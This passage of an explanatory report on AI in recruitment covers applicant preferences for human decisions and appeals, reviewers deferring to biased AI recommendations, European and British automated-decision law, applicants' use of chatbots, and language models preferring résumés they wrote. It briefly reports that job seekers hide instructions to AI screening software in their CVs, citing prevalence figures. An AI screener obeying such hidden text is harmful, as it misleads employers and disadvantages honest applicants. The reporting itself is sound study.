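- whether a person will review a rejection (the appeal)
- whether an independent auditor has checked the system for bias

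The researchers measured the effect of a feature by comparing how often people chose systems with and without it:

effect = share chosen with the feature − share chosen without it.

People chose 57.9% of the systems that offered an appeal and 42.3% of those that did not, a difference of 15.6 percentage points. The researchers set the other features at random, so systems with an appeal were no better in other respects on average, and the appeal itself must account for the difference. This measure does not show how many people want an appeal, because a few strong preferences can affect it as much as many weak ones.

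| Feature | Effect (points) | Change in the effect as wrongful rejections rise from 10% to 30% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides, in either arrangement | 27.2 | −4.6 |
| Appeal | 15.6 | +0.1 |
| Opt-out | 12.9 | +0.5 |
| Explanation | 12.8 | +1.0 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 | +1.2 |

Compared with AI deciding alone, having a person decide with AI suggestions added 28.7 points, and having a person choose among applicants the AI had passed added 25.7. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% added 28.5 points, about as much as putting a person in charge. The researchers warn against treating these effects as an exchange rate, so the results don't show that applicants would accept 200 more wrongful rejections per 1,000 qualified people in return for a human decision. The 200 people wrongly rejected might also view that trade differently from other applicants.

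Three-quarters of the job seekers said AI had evaluated them before. Their preference for a person was about as strong as everyone else's, so experience with AI evaluation does not seem to weaken it.

### Whether applicants want more than accuracy

The last column of the table tests the two reasons. An appeal can correct more mistakes when a system makes more of them. In this experiment, each percentage point of wrongful rejection was worth about 1.4 points of choice. If people expected an appeal to rescue half of those wrongly rejected, it would save five qualified people in every hundred at the lowest error rate and fifteen at the highest. Its value should then have risen from about 7 points to about 21. It rose by only 0.1 points, and the data rule out a rise much above 2.

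The opt-out, the explanation and the audit also kept their value. Before looking at the data, the researchers decided to treat changes of up to five points as negligible, and all four features stayed within that limit. The value of a human decision fell slightly at the highest error rate, the opposite of what the accuracy argument predicts, but the fall was not significant in a second statistical model and deserves little weight.

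The simplest evidence that people care about more than accuracy is that they wanted a human decision even when shown each system's error rate. Anyone who believed that rate could not have expected a person to lower it. But some may not have believed it. Others may have taken an appeal as a sign that the employer was confident in its system, or doubted that appeals work when mistakes are common. These beliefs would keep the value people placed on an appeal steady across error rates, even if respect played no role.

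Haste could also explain the flat pattern. The average payment and hourly rate imply that people spent about five minutes on the whole survey. Someone in a hurry might count each system's attractive features and pick the system with more. That would produce the same pattern whatever their reasons for liking an appeal. The job seekers did read the error rates, since 92% later recalled that these had varied, but reading two features is easier than working out how one changes the value of the other.

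The experiment is good evidence that applicants don't calculate the value of an appeal from the mistakes it would correct. It is weaker evidence that respect in particular explains the result. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that dignity, a person's standing and distrust of unaccountable systems would all produce this pattern.

The choices in the American experiment were hypothetical, nobody could refuse both systems, and the panel does not represent all American job seekers. The safeguards also had no drawbacks, whereas a real appeal takes time and may fail. In the call-centre experiment in the Philippines, where a human interview meant waiting, most of the applicants who chose an interviewer picked the AI. But a recruiter made the final decision either way, so those applicants kept the feature that mattered most in the American experiment.

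Respondents were also asked whether an employer has the right to decide this way and whether they would apply to one that did. On a five-point scale, the answers averaged 2.85 for the employer's right and 3.24 for applying. Those who doubted the practice were generally less willing to apply, but 7.8% of the sample, about 150 people, rejected the employer's right and still intended to apply, much as Dana went ahead with an interview she objected to.

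None of this proves that employers owe anyone a human decision, because people can want things they have no right to. Applicants' preferences also don't show which safeguard protects them best. They valued an appeal more than twice as much as a bias audit, perhaps because an audit gives an individual nothing to use. But if the software marks down an older applicant for her long career, she has no way of knowing that it does this to everyone her age, while an audit that covered age could detect the pattern.

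### Three borderline cases

In the experiment, "human decides" was a label on a screen. Employers use the same words for very different arrangements. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and the software lets 100 of them through.

In the most common borderline case, a recruiter reads those 100 applications and nobody reads the other 900. The recruiter has therefore made a decision about the people who get interviews, but not about those who complain that they didn't. *Algorithms in the hiring room*, a commentary by the law firm Browne Jacobson, notes that many employers will have assumed that reviewing a shortlist was enough. The job seekers in the experiment seem to have found it nearly enough, since this arrangement gained almost as many points as one in which a person considers everyone. The gap between the two arrangements also stayed the same as errors rose, even though a recruiter can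 correct a wrongful rejection only by seeing the rejected applications. Perhaps the job seekers imagined that their own applications would be among the 100 that the recruiter reads.

If the recruiter also confirms the 900 rejections, at 300 an hour, each one gets 12 seconds. In Britain, the ICO asks whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. A recruiter who merely applies the software's result has not decided, and helping to design the scoring months earlier does not count either. Speed alone doesn't show whether the recruiter has really decided. Twelve seconds is enough to see that an applicant for a driving job has no licence, but not to weigh up a career.

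In the last case, the software rejects 900 people and a recruiter looks only at those who appeal. The original rejections are automated, because the recruiter gets involved only after they have taken effect. The review can still be a real decision if the recruiter reads the application afresh and there is a place left to offer. But it catches errors only if the people who were wrongly rejected appeal. Dana has no reason to suspect that the parser lost her table, so she may not appeal, while someone with no payroll experience may do so out of confidence.

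An employer can also easily run a sham appeals process, and can gain goodwill from reviews that never reverse a rejection if people feel better treated even when their input changes nothing. Applicants and regulators would learn more from how many appeals succeed than from whether an employer offers them.

Employers' accounts are a poor guide to whether a person really makes the decision. A government survey cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, found that 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its output, and 67% reported significant checking. The ICO also notes that many organisations describe their systems as decision support, and takes this as a sign that fully automated decisions are rare. That is hard to reconcile with its own work on recruitment, which found that many employers were probably making automated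 decisions without realising it.

### Fifty hours for one vacancy

Reading 1,000 applications at three minutes each takes 50 hours. The table compares this with the time needed for the borderline cases, assuming that 90 of the 900 rejected applicants appeal and that each appeal takes ten minutes.

| Arrangement | Recruiter's time | Who gets a considered human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read everyone | 50 hours | All 1,000 |
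| Read only those who passed | 5 hours | 100 |
| Read those who passed and confirm the rejections at 12 seconds each | 8 hours | 100, plus people rejected for an obvious reason |
| Read those who passed and review appeals | 20 hours | 190 |

If an hour of a recruiter's time costs £20, reading every application costs £1,000, or £1 each. That is little compared with a year's salary, and if the employer is hiring 20 trainees from the same pool, it comes to £50 per job. A company with 100 such vacancies a year would need 5,000 hours, or roughly three full-time recruiters. Many large employers could afford this, but whether they should depends on what applicants gain. The extra reading doesn't create more jobs, but it changes which qualified people get them and ensures that a person reads the other applications too.

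The employer also loses most of the benefit it bought the software for. In the ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), the regulator accepts that automation can help applicants as well as employers by handling large numbers of applications consistently and quickly. A recruiter who has spent forty hours reading applications may be neither consistent nor quick.

An employer could save time by closing the vacancy after 300 applications, which would take 15 hours to read. The other 700 people would then get no consideration, only because they applied later. It would be fairer to save time by reading a random sample of the rejected applications. This could reveal that the parser loses tables, which would help many applicants whose applications no recruiter read. But it would satisfy only the demand for accuracy, because no person would have read the rejected applications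 outside the sample.

### Whether reviewers correct the software

All of this assumes that a person who looks at an application will judge it independently. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 528 people in the United States, using simulated AI recommendations that favoured one race.

In each task, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, two of them white and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was plainly unqualified. All were men, and the researchers signalled race through names and membership of student and cultural associations. Because participants had to choose three people, most had to favour one group. They saw no recommendations in the first task. In later tasks, the recommendations were balanced, moderately biased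 or completely one-sided. The researchers based the moderate bias on tests of real language models.

The table gives the results for the eight well-paid occupations in the study.

| AI recommendation | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants chose more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | no recommendation | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately in favour of white candidates | 74% | 75% |
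| Always in favour of white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Always against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed no clear preference by race when they chose without AI recommendations, but when the recommendations were moderately biased, their choices showed almost exactly the same bias. They went against the most extreme recommendations only about one time in ten. The pattern was similar in the low-paid occupations. Even people who said the recommendations were poor changed their choices, in some conditions by a lot. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand, as in some workplace training, shifted choices by up to 13%, but no individual comparison was statistically clear.

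This finding suggests that employers can't rely on a reviewer to remove bias, though the study's design made it easy to defer to the AI. The four main candidates were equally good, so following the AI's recommendation was a reasonable way to break the tie and didn't lead participants to choose a worse candidate. Nobody told the participants that the AI was biased, and none of them saw enough tasks to spot a pattern. Most were not professional recruiters, although hiring experience made no detectable difference.

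The experiment is therefore better evidence about close decisions than about plain mistakes like Dana's lost table. One of its other results is discouraging about plain mistakes too. In 15% of the original 2,300 tasks, participants chose the unqualified candidate, whose résumé was for a different occupation and whom the AI never recommended. Wilson and colleagues excluded these tasks from their analysis as failures of attention. A real recruiter has more at stake than someone earning $8.65 for a survey, but anyone reading quickly will make some errors of this kind.

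Kaya and Bogers's later study of real recruiters is more encouraging. The Jobindex recruiters partly corrected the gender imbalance in the program's list. They could run their own searches, and the candidates differed in ways that gave them reasons to disagree with the program. The two studies are compatible, because people seem to defer to a program when they are short of time and have little else to go on, and to defer less when they can look for their own candidates.

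People who overrule the software can make worse decisions than it would have. In the study by Hoffman and colleagues, managers who overrode a hiring test tended to pick people who left sooner. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which adding a person made people more willing to use an automated system but made its decisions less accurate. Employers who want both accuracy and respect may find that involving a person improves one but reduces the other.

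How a product displays its results probably matters too. *Humanless Resources?*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in July 2026, tested two recruitment platforms and found that they presented the algorithm's assessment as the default. An employer could ask for a product that has recruiters record their own view of an application before they see the score. It could also test its recruiters by adding to the rejections 20 good applications that the software is known to have misread. A recruiter who rescues only two of them, rather than 18, is confirming the software's decisions, even if the job description calls for reviewing them.

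### The European rule and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An employer that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

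The exception for contracts may cover some automated screening. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European regulators accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. An employer with 50 hours of reading to do would find it harder to argue that the task is impossible. Consent is a doubtful basis for automated hiring decisions, because an applicant who fears being rejected for refusing has not agreed freely.

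Employers usually answer that a person makes the decision. The EU's Court of Justice weakened that answer in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The evidence showed that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. Otherwise the applicant would be less protected, because the bank did not know how the score worked and the agency claimed to have decided nothing.

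By the same reasoning, a match score could count as a decision. If an employer nearly always rejects people who score below 70, Dana's 66 may have decided the outcome before a recruiter acted. The comparison is imperfect because SCHUFA calculated its scores as an independent business, while many vendors run software on the employer's behalf and with the employer's weights. The employer would then probably be responsible for both the score and the rejection, so it would have even less of an excuse.

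Regulators have begun to impose large penalties under Article 22, though none of those described here was for hiring. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 on Uber for automatically deactivating drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and for telling them too little about it. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the authority's deputy chair said the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human". The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Article 22 also covers job applicants, although their injury is less obvious than that of drivers who lose their income.

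In November 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data regulators, chose recruitment using AI as the subject of its joint enforcement action for 2027. The French regulator, CNIL, announced the choice in *Actualité du CEPD*.

### Britain's safeguards after the decision

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the version of Article 22 that Britain inherited from the EU. Since 5 February 2026, the British rule has been a permission with safeguards rather than a ban with exceptions. An employer that lets software reject applicants can now rely on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* notes that the EU has not loosened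 its restrictions in the same way.

In return, the employer must tell applicants about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The employer that rejects 900 people by software and reviews only appeals could therefore be acting lawfully in Britain, if it tells people what it has done and the reviews are genuine. It is also relying on most of them not to appeal, because reviewing all 900 cases at ten minutes each would take 150 hours, three times as long as reading every application in the first place.

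The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so the safeguards do not cover a decision with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced it. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) describes this rule for public authorities, but it applies to employers too. Suppose a recruiter reads Dana's application properly but lets a biased recommendation sway the decision, as the participants in Wilson's experiment did, and rejects her. Dana then has no right under these provisions to a second look, though she would have had one if the software had rejected her without human involvement.

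The ICO says employers must either apply the safeguards, which include offering an appeal, or make sure a person is meaningfully involved in the decision about every candidate, including the low scorers. An employer that does neither breaks the law. An employer that carefully reviews every candidate doesn't have to offer an appeal, but applicants in the American experiment wanted one as well as a human decision, and they valued it no less when a person was already involved.

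The regulator has so far preferred persuasion to penalties. All 16 employers it thought were probably making automated decisions agreed to act on its recommendations. On 31 March the ICO published its draft guidance on the new rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), for consultation. Another law firm, Edwin Coe, wrote in *AI and recruitment* that it expected a final version later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice.

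### The EU AI Act's delayed duties

Unlike either data protection law, the EU's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk and requires human oversight of it. The maker must design the system so that people can oversee it, and the employer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Makers must also help overseers stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system's output that Wilson and colleagues observed.

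| Law | Can software reject an applicant on its own? | Can the applicant demand a human review? |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Only under one of three exceptions | Generally yes, if the decision was solely automated |
| British law since February 2026 | Yes, with safeguards and stricter conditions for sensitive data | Yes, if the decision was solely automated |
| EU AI Act | It sets no general ban, but people must oversee the system | No, the oversight duty gives no such right |

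A trained employee could oversee the software by monitoring it, checking samples and stopping it when it goes wrong, without deciding on Dana's application or even opening it. EURES therefore overstates the Act when it tells job seekers that no AI tool can make a final hiring decision without a qualified human in the loop. New York City's rules require even less. As Wang and colleagues note, employers there must explain how to request an alternative process but do not have to provide one.

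The AI Act's hiring duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, writes that checks on organisations that use high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027. On 27 August 2026, EURES was still telling job seekers that their protection had started on 2 August.

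## Applicants' own use of AI

Job seekers in the EU are still waiting for the AI Act's protections, but they can already use AI on their own applications. They can do so in several ways, which deserve different judgements. Dana could polish her application by asking a chatbot to correct her spelling. She could tailor it by having the chatbot describe her real experience in the words of the job posting and turn her table of payroll software into plain text. She could apply in bulk by letting a program send her CV to 200 vacancies. Or she could deceive employers by having the chatbot invent a payroll certificate.

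An applicant who invents a certificate misleads the employer about what she can do, but one who converts a list on her résumé to plain text gives the employer a more accurate picture, because the parser can then read it.

### How common each use is

*The Resume Report 2026* (Kurtuy, 2026) has the most useful figures because its survey had separate questions about these practices. The survey of 2,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 was conducted in May for Novoresume, which sells résumé-building software.

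| Use | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Polishing | 19.8% used AI only for this when they last updated their résumé |
| Tailoring | 20.8% use AI to adapt their résumé to a job |
| Applying in bulk | 23.5% have used a program that applies for them, 7.1% regularly |
| Deception | 2.9% have used AI to invent experience, accomplishments or credentials |

The groups overlap, and in all 42.6% of Kurtuy's respondents had used AI in some way when they last updated their résumé. Surveys of job seekers give higher figures, such as 54% in a Robert Walters survey covered in HRreview's *Most job applications ‘ignored’*, probably because some of Kurtuy's respondents had not updated a résumé for years. The job site iHire found that 29.3% of job seekers had used AI to write or customise an application in 2025, up from 17.3% in 2024. In Britain, CV-Library found that almost three in ten candidates were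 writing for AI recruitment software, about three times the previous year's figure, according to The Global Recruiter's *Candidates writing for AI, not recruiters* (2026).

Most dishonesty on résumés doesn't seem to require AI. In Kurtuy's survey, 37.3% of respondents admitted to something inaccurate, and 6.8% had claimed a qualification they lacked. People who let AI write most or all of their résumé were three times as likely to admit an inaccuracy as people who used no AI (74.8% against 24.6%). That doesn't show that AI made them dishonest, since people willing to take one shortcut may take others. Some applicants also hide instructions to screening software in their CV files. In Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), 41% of American job seekers admitted doing this, but *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) reports that researchers found such text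 in only about 1% of 200,000 real résumés.

Some cases fall between tailoring and deception. *Job seekers are using AI to hide their age from recruiters* (Sandle, 2026) reported that candidates were removing signs of age and seniority because they feared human judgement as much as automated screening. Leaving out a graduation year hides something the employer shouldn't be using anyway, but changing the year is a lie. Greenhouse found that 36% of American job seekers had used AI to alter their appearance, voice or background in a video interview, but that figure doesn't separate people who tidied up their background from those who used a false face.

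TechRadar ran several stories about applicants' use of AI in November 2026, but their headlines concern people's beliefs and reactions, not how common each practice is. Cawley (2026) reports in *A CV used to be a candidate's account of themselves* that most recruiters don't believe anyone writes their own CV any more. If Kurtuy's respondents told the truth, those recruiters are wrong about most people, because 57.4% had used no AI when they last updated their résumé and only 7.5% had let AI write most or all of it.

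However, people who use AI send more applications, so they account for a larger share of what recruiters see. Kurtuy's respondents who tailored their applications with AI sent an average of 24.0 in their last search, compared with 14.8 for those who tailored by hand. On those figures, AI tailored about 30% of all applications, although only 21% of people used it this way. The share is about 40% if it includes automatic tailoring by résumé-building software.

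### The feedback loop

Daniel Chait, Greenhouse's chief executive, says that hiring is in an "AI doom loop". It works like this:

1. AI makes applications cheaper, so people send more of them. In Greenhouse's survey, 49% of American job seekers were sending more than a year earlier.
2. Employers receive more applications than they can read, so they automate the screening.
3. Applicants expect software to read their CVs, so they write for it. The recruitment firm Hays tells them that a CV needs keywords that match the job description.
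4. Each application is less likely to succeed, so people send still more.

Suppose 100 people each send 10 applications, and employers have 50 interview places between them. Each application has a 5% chance of leading to an interview, and the average person gets half an interview. If AI lets everyone send 20, the chance falls to 2.5% and the average person still gets half an interview, but employers have twice as much to read. Anyone who goes back to 10 while the others send 20 gets a quarter of an interview on average. So each person has a reason to keep sending 20, even though they would be just as well off if everyone sent 10.

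Bulk applications appear to have diminishing returns. Kurtuy found that regular users of automatic application programs sent an average of 30 applications and got 4.2 interviews, while people who had never used one sent 13 and got 2.4. Users therefore got 14 interviews per 100 applications, compared with 18 for non-users. The programs may have applied to less suitable jobs, or weaker candidates may have been more inclined to use them. But users still got more interviews in total, which is what matters to job seekers.

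The evidence that applicants' and employers' use of AI drive each other is mostly circumstantial. Paoli (2025) reported in *Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters* that applications through LinkedIn had risen by more than 45% in a year, due in part to AI tools, but a weak job market would also increase applications. Employers' automation can't simply be a response to chatbots, because Pymetrics was already screening applicants in 2018, four years before ChatGPT came out.

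The third step has better support, at least from what applicants say. HR Dive reported that 77% of 1,001 American job seekers surveyed by the job site Monster worried that software would filter out their résumé before a person saw it. One job seeker quoted by IT Brief UK, three months out of work, had avoided AI interviews but concluded that if AI was going to screen applicants, it made sense to use AI to get past the screening.

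### What a tailored letter used to show

When a letter took effort to write, an employer could learn something from the fact that an applicant had sent one. Suppose a new job would bring an applicant a benefit of £10,000, and a tailored letter raises the chance of getting it by half a percentage point. The letter is then worth £50 to the applicant. Dana knows payroll and can write the letter in an hour, which costs her £20 of her time. Sam has never run a payroll and would need four hours, or £80 of his time, to learn enough to write a convincing one, so only Dana writes a letter. The employer can then favour tailored letters even if it doesn't believe what they say.

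Economists call this a costly signal, an idea that Michael Spence applied to the job market in 1973. It works only if the signal is harder for the less suitable person to send. Once a chatbot can write either letter for £1, Dana and Sam both send one, and although the average letter is better than before, the employer can no longer tell them apart by their letters.

Korn Ferry (2026), a recruitment firm, gives an example from finance. A recruiter was impressed by a candidate who mentioned skills such as "building three-statement models", then saw the same phrases from another candidate the next day and from several more after that.

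### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

The best evidence on how applicants' use of AI changes hiring comes from Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs by sending a price and a brief written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used a language model to measure how closely proposals for coding jobs on the site addressed the job posting. Before applicants had chatbots, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it predicted who would complete the job successfully. After chatbots spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted success.

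Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market as it was before chatbots and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers lost nothing overall, because lower wages made up for less able workers, so the losses fell on workers, especially the most able. Because the simulation removed the signal completely and the researchers had to infer ability from how people bid and wrote, the results are a better guide to who would lose than to how much they would lose.

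Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened after 19 April 2023, when the same website introduced a one-click tool for writing cover letters. Only members on certain paid plans could use the tool, so the researchers could compare them with other workers before and after its introduction. Their data covered 5.8 million bids for about 114,000 jobs over eight months.

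Using the tool made letters much more tailored (by 1.31 standard deviations), and workers who had previously written generic letters improved most. Access to it may also have raised the chance of hearing from an employer by about 5%, but that result was fragile. Across the market, the link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%. GPT-4 had come out five weeks before the tool, so some of that weakening may be due to chatbots in general.

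The link weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. Employers had become suspicious of good letters in general, so applicants who wrote their own got less for the effort because others were using the tool. Employers who had hired on the site before became more sceptical than newcomers did.

Employers instead gave more weight to workers' reputation scores, which reflect their past jobs and reviews on the site, and the link between reputation and getting a reply grew 22% stronger. This favours established workers over people trying to get their first job. The scores may also be a poor replacement, since Galdin and Silbert estimated that reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in workers' ability.

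Unlike the simulation, the real market showed no detectable change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs. But letters had lost only part of their value, and five months may be too short for the rest of the market to adjust. Neither study shows how much employers lose when filling permanent jobs, for which they can also check references and interview applicants.

Experiments suggest that evaluators become less accurate, though only fairly modestly, when applicants use generative AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites work by Cowgill and colleagues, who found that evaluators in hiring and start-up investing became 4% to 9% less accurate when applicants had ChatGPT. It also cites a field experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which job seekers who got writing help from a tool that didn't generate text got more jobs and higher wages, and employers showed no sign of being less satisfied.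 So polishing seems to help employers see what an applicant has to offer, whereas generating the whole letter can hide how little the applicant put into it.

### Models that prefer their own writing

Human employers became more sceptical of AI-written applications, but screening software may reward them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several language models produce their own versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots were common. The models then compared the versions, as a recruiter's software might, and consistently chose their own over the human original. After the researchers controlled for quality, the bias they measured ranged from 67% to 82% across the major models.

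The models were less consistent in preferring their own text to another model's. DeepSeek-V3 strongly favoured its own résumés over Llama's, while GPT-4o and Llama showed no consistent preference. An applicant may therefore get much of the benefit from any good chatbot, without knowing which one the employer uses.

Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. If a self-written résumé had a 10% chance of being shortlisted, one written with the model would have a 12.3% to 16% chance. The gap was among the largest in accounting.

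The result depends on how well the researchers separated style from quality, which is difficult because clearer writing does make a résumé better. The models are also older than those an employer would buy today. But employers can test for the same bias. In the study, telling the model to ignore who or what had written a résumé, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, cut the bias by between 17% and 63%.

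Applicants can face opposite pressures at different stages of one application. In November, *Neither side thinks hiring is working* (Cawley, 2026) reported that young job seekers were rewriting their CVs because they worried about sounding like AI. Later that month, *Job applicants know AI is reading their CV* (Cawley, 2026) reported that applicants were rewriting theirs to get past the first hurdle.

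### Whether applicants' AI justifies employers' AI

Employers can argue that applicants who use AI to write their applications can hardly object when employers use AI to read them. Applicants make the same argument in reverse. Stephen Harris, who was looking for a job in technical support, said it would be fair for him to stop using AI when recruiters stopped screening with it, according to Recruiting News Network.

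In a TopResume survey of 600 American hiring managers, nearly 20% said they would reject an applicant for an AI-generated résumé or cover letter. But as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce points out, their own organisations might use AI to screen applications.

The argument also doesn't apply to people who object to both practices, and there may be many of them in Britain. On 27 March 2024, YouGov (2024) asked 3,607 adults whether it was okay for candidates "to fill out their applications using AI". Seventy per cent said it was not and 14% said it was. A slightly smaller share, 64%, objected to employers' use in July 2026. The two polls had different respondents, so they don't show how many people object to both. Attitudes to applicants' use may also have softened in the more than two years between the polls, as more people used AI for applications.

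For the argument to work against applicants who do use AI, their use must be like the employer's in the ways that matter. The two uses differ most in power. A recruiter can ignore a letter that a chatbot wrote for Dana, but software that rejects her ends her application. If she refuses to be screened by it, she loses her chance at the job, while the employer still has 253 other applicants.

Employers and applicants also have different duties to disclose. Some laws require employers to tell applicants about screening software. Applicants must not lie, but no comparable rule requires them to disclose help such as spelling correction. In Greenhouse's survey, 74% of American job seekers used AI themselves and 87% said employers should be open about their use of it. Expecting more openness from employers is defensible when they are making a decision about the applicant, though it looks like a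 double standard. It is less defensible if the employer is using a cover letter to test writing, say for a job as a journalist, and has asked applicants to write it themselves.

An error also usually harms the applicant more than the employer. A misleading AI-written CV may waste an hour of an interviewer's time, although it can also take an interview place from someone honest, and a bad hire is expensive. A mistaken rejection can deprive the applicant of a job. Employers also make mistakes when they try to catch applicants using AI. *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people* (Cawley, 2026) reported a study in which 90% of recruiters admitted turning away real candidates they thought were AI, though the figure doesn't measure how often they did so.

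The employers' argument is partly right. Someone who lets a program send 200 applications has a weak claim that 200 recruiters each owe them three minutes of attention. An employer may also reasonably use AI for the kind of help that applicants get from it, such as summarising a long CV. But the employer can't tell which applicants spent an evening on their applications, and other people's shortcuts don't cancel what it owes to Dana. An applicant's use of AI also doesn't excuse software that discriminates or loses half a CV.

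### Ways out, and who would lose by them

A cap on applications would directly reduce their number. In the example with 100 people, a limit of 10 each would restore the 5% chance and halve the reading, and the average person would lose nothing. The cap would affect young people most. Kurtuy's respondents aged 18 to 27 sent an average of 21.9 applications in their last search, while those aged 60 to 64 sent 8.9. A single website can enforce a cap, but nobody can enforce one across a whole job market.

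Freelancer.com already caps the number of bids members can make. Free members get 6 a month, while paying members get 50 for $4.99 or 100 for $8.95, so the limit is looser for people with money. Cover letters there lost half their value despite the cap. A cap limits how many letters people send but doesn't make each one harder to write, although a much tighter cap might make people choose more carefully which jobs to apply for.

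Work samples test ability more directly. An employer could ask applicants to find three mistakes in a payslip. Dana and Ruth would both do well, however the parser had processed their CVs. But applicants working at home can give the payslip to a chatbot, so the employer would have to supervise the test unless it is happy for its staff to use AI in the same way. A half-hour task would also take 254 applicants a total of 127 unpaid hours for one vacancy, and people with jobs or children have the least time to spare. In the Robert Walters survey, 58% of candidates said they wouldn't apply for a job that required extensive steps.

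In-person stages make secret help much harder, and 39% of American hiring managers told Greenhouse they were holding more in-person interviews to check that candidates were genuine. Most of the British public would prefer to meet the interviewer. But in-person interviews disadvantage people who live far away, can't easily get time off or have a disability that makes travel hard. An employer also can't meet all 254 applicants, so it still needs some way to choose the first 13.

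If employers do nothing else, they are likely to fall back on work history, as they did on Freelancer.com. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) explains why this can be rational. In its model, an employer can see qualifications and work history but has to rely on applicants' own reports for everything else, and some applicants are much better than others at manipulating those reports. As that difference grows, the best hiring rule comes closer and closer to ignoring the reports. School leavers and career changers would lose most. Qian and Yu propose admitting people with strong records directly and keeping a separate route for some of the others to get in on the strength of their reports. In the model, this recovers nearly all of the benefit the reports can still provide, but nobody seems to have tried it on real applicants.

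Another proposal lets applicants choose who evaluates them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites research by Jabarian and Reshidi (2025) in which stronger and weaker applicants chose differently between an AI and a human evaluator, so the employer could learn something about them from their choice. That would help an employer that can no longer learn much from cover letters. But an applicant might opt out of AI evaluation because the software handles their stammer badly, and the employer could take that choice as evidence of how good they are at the job.
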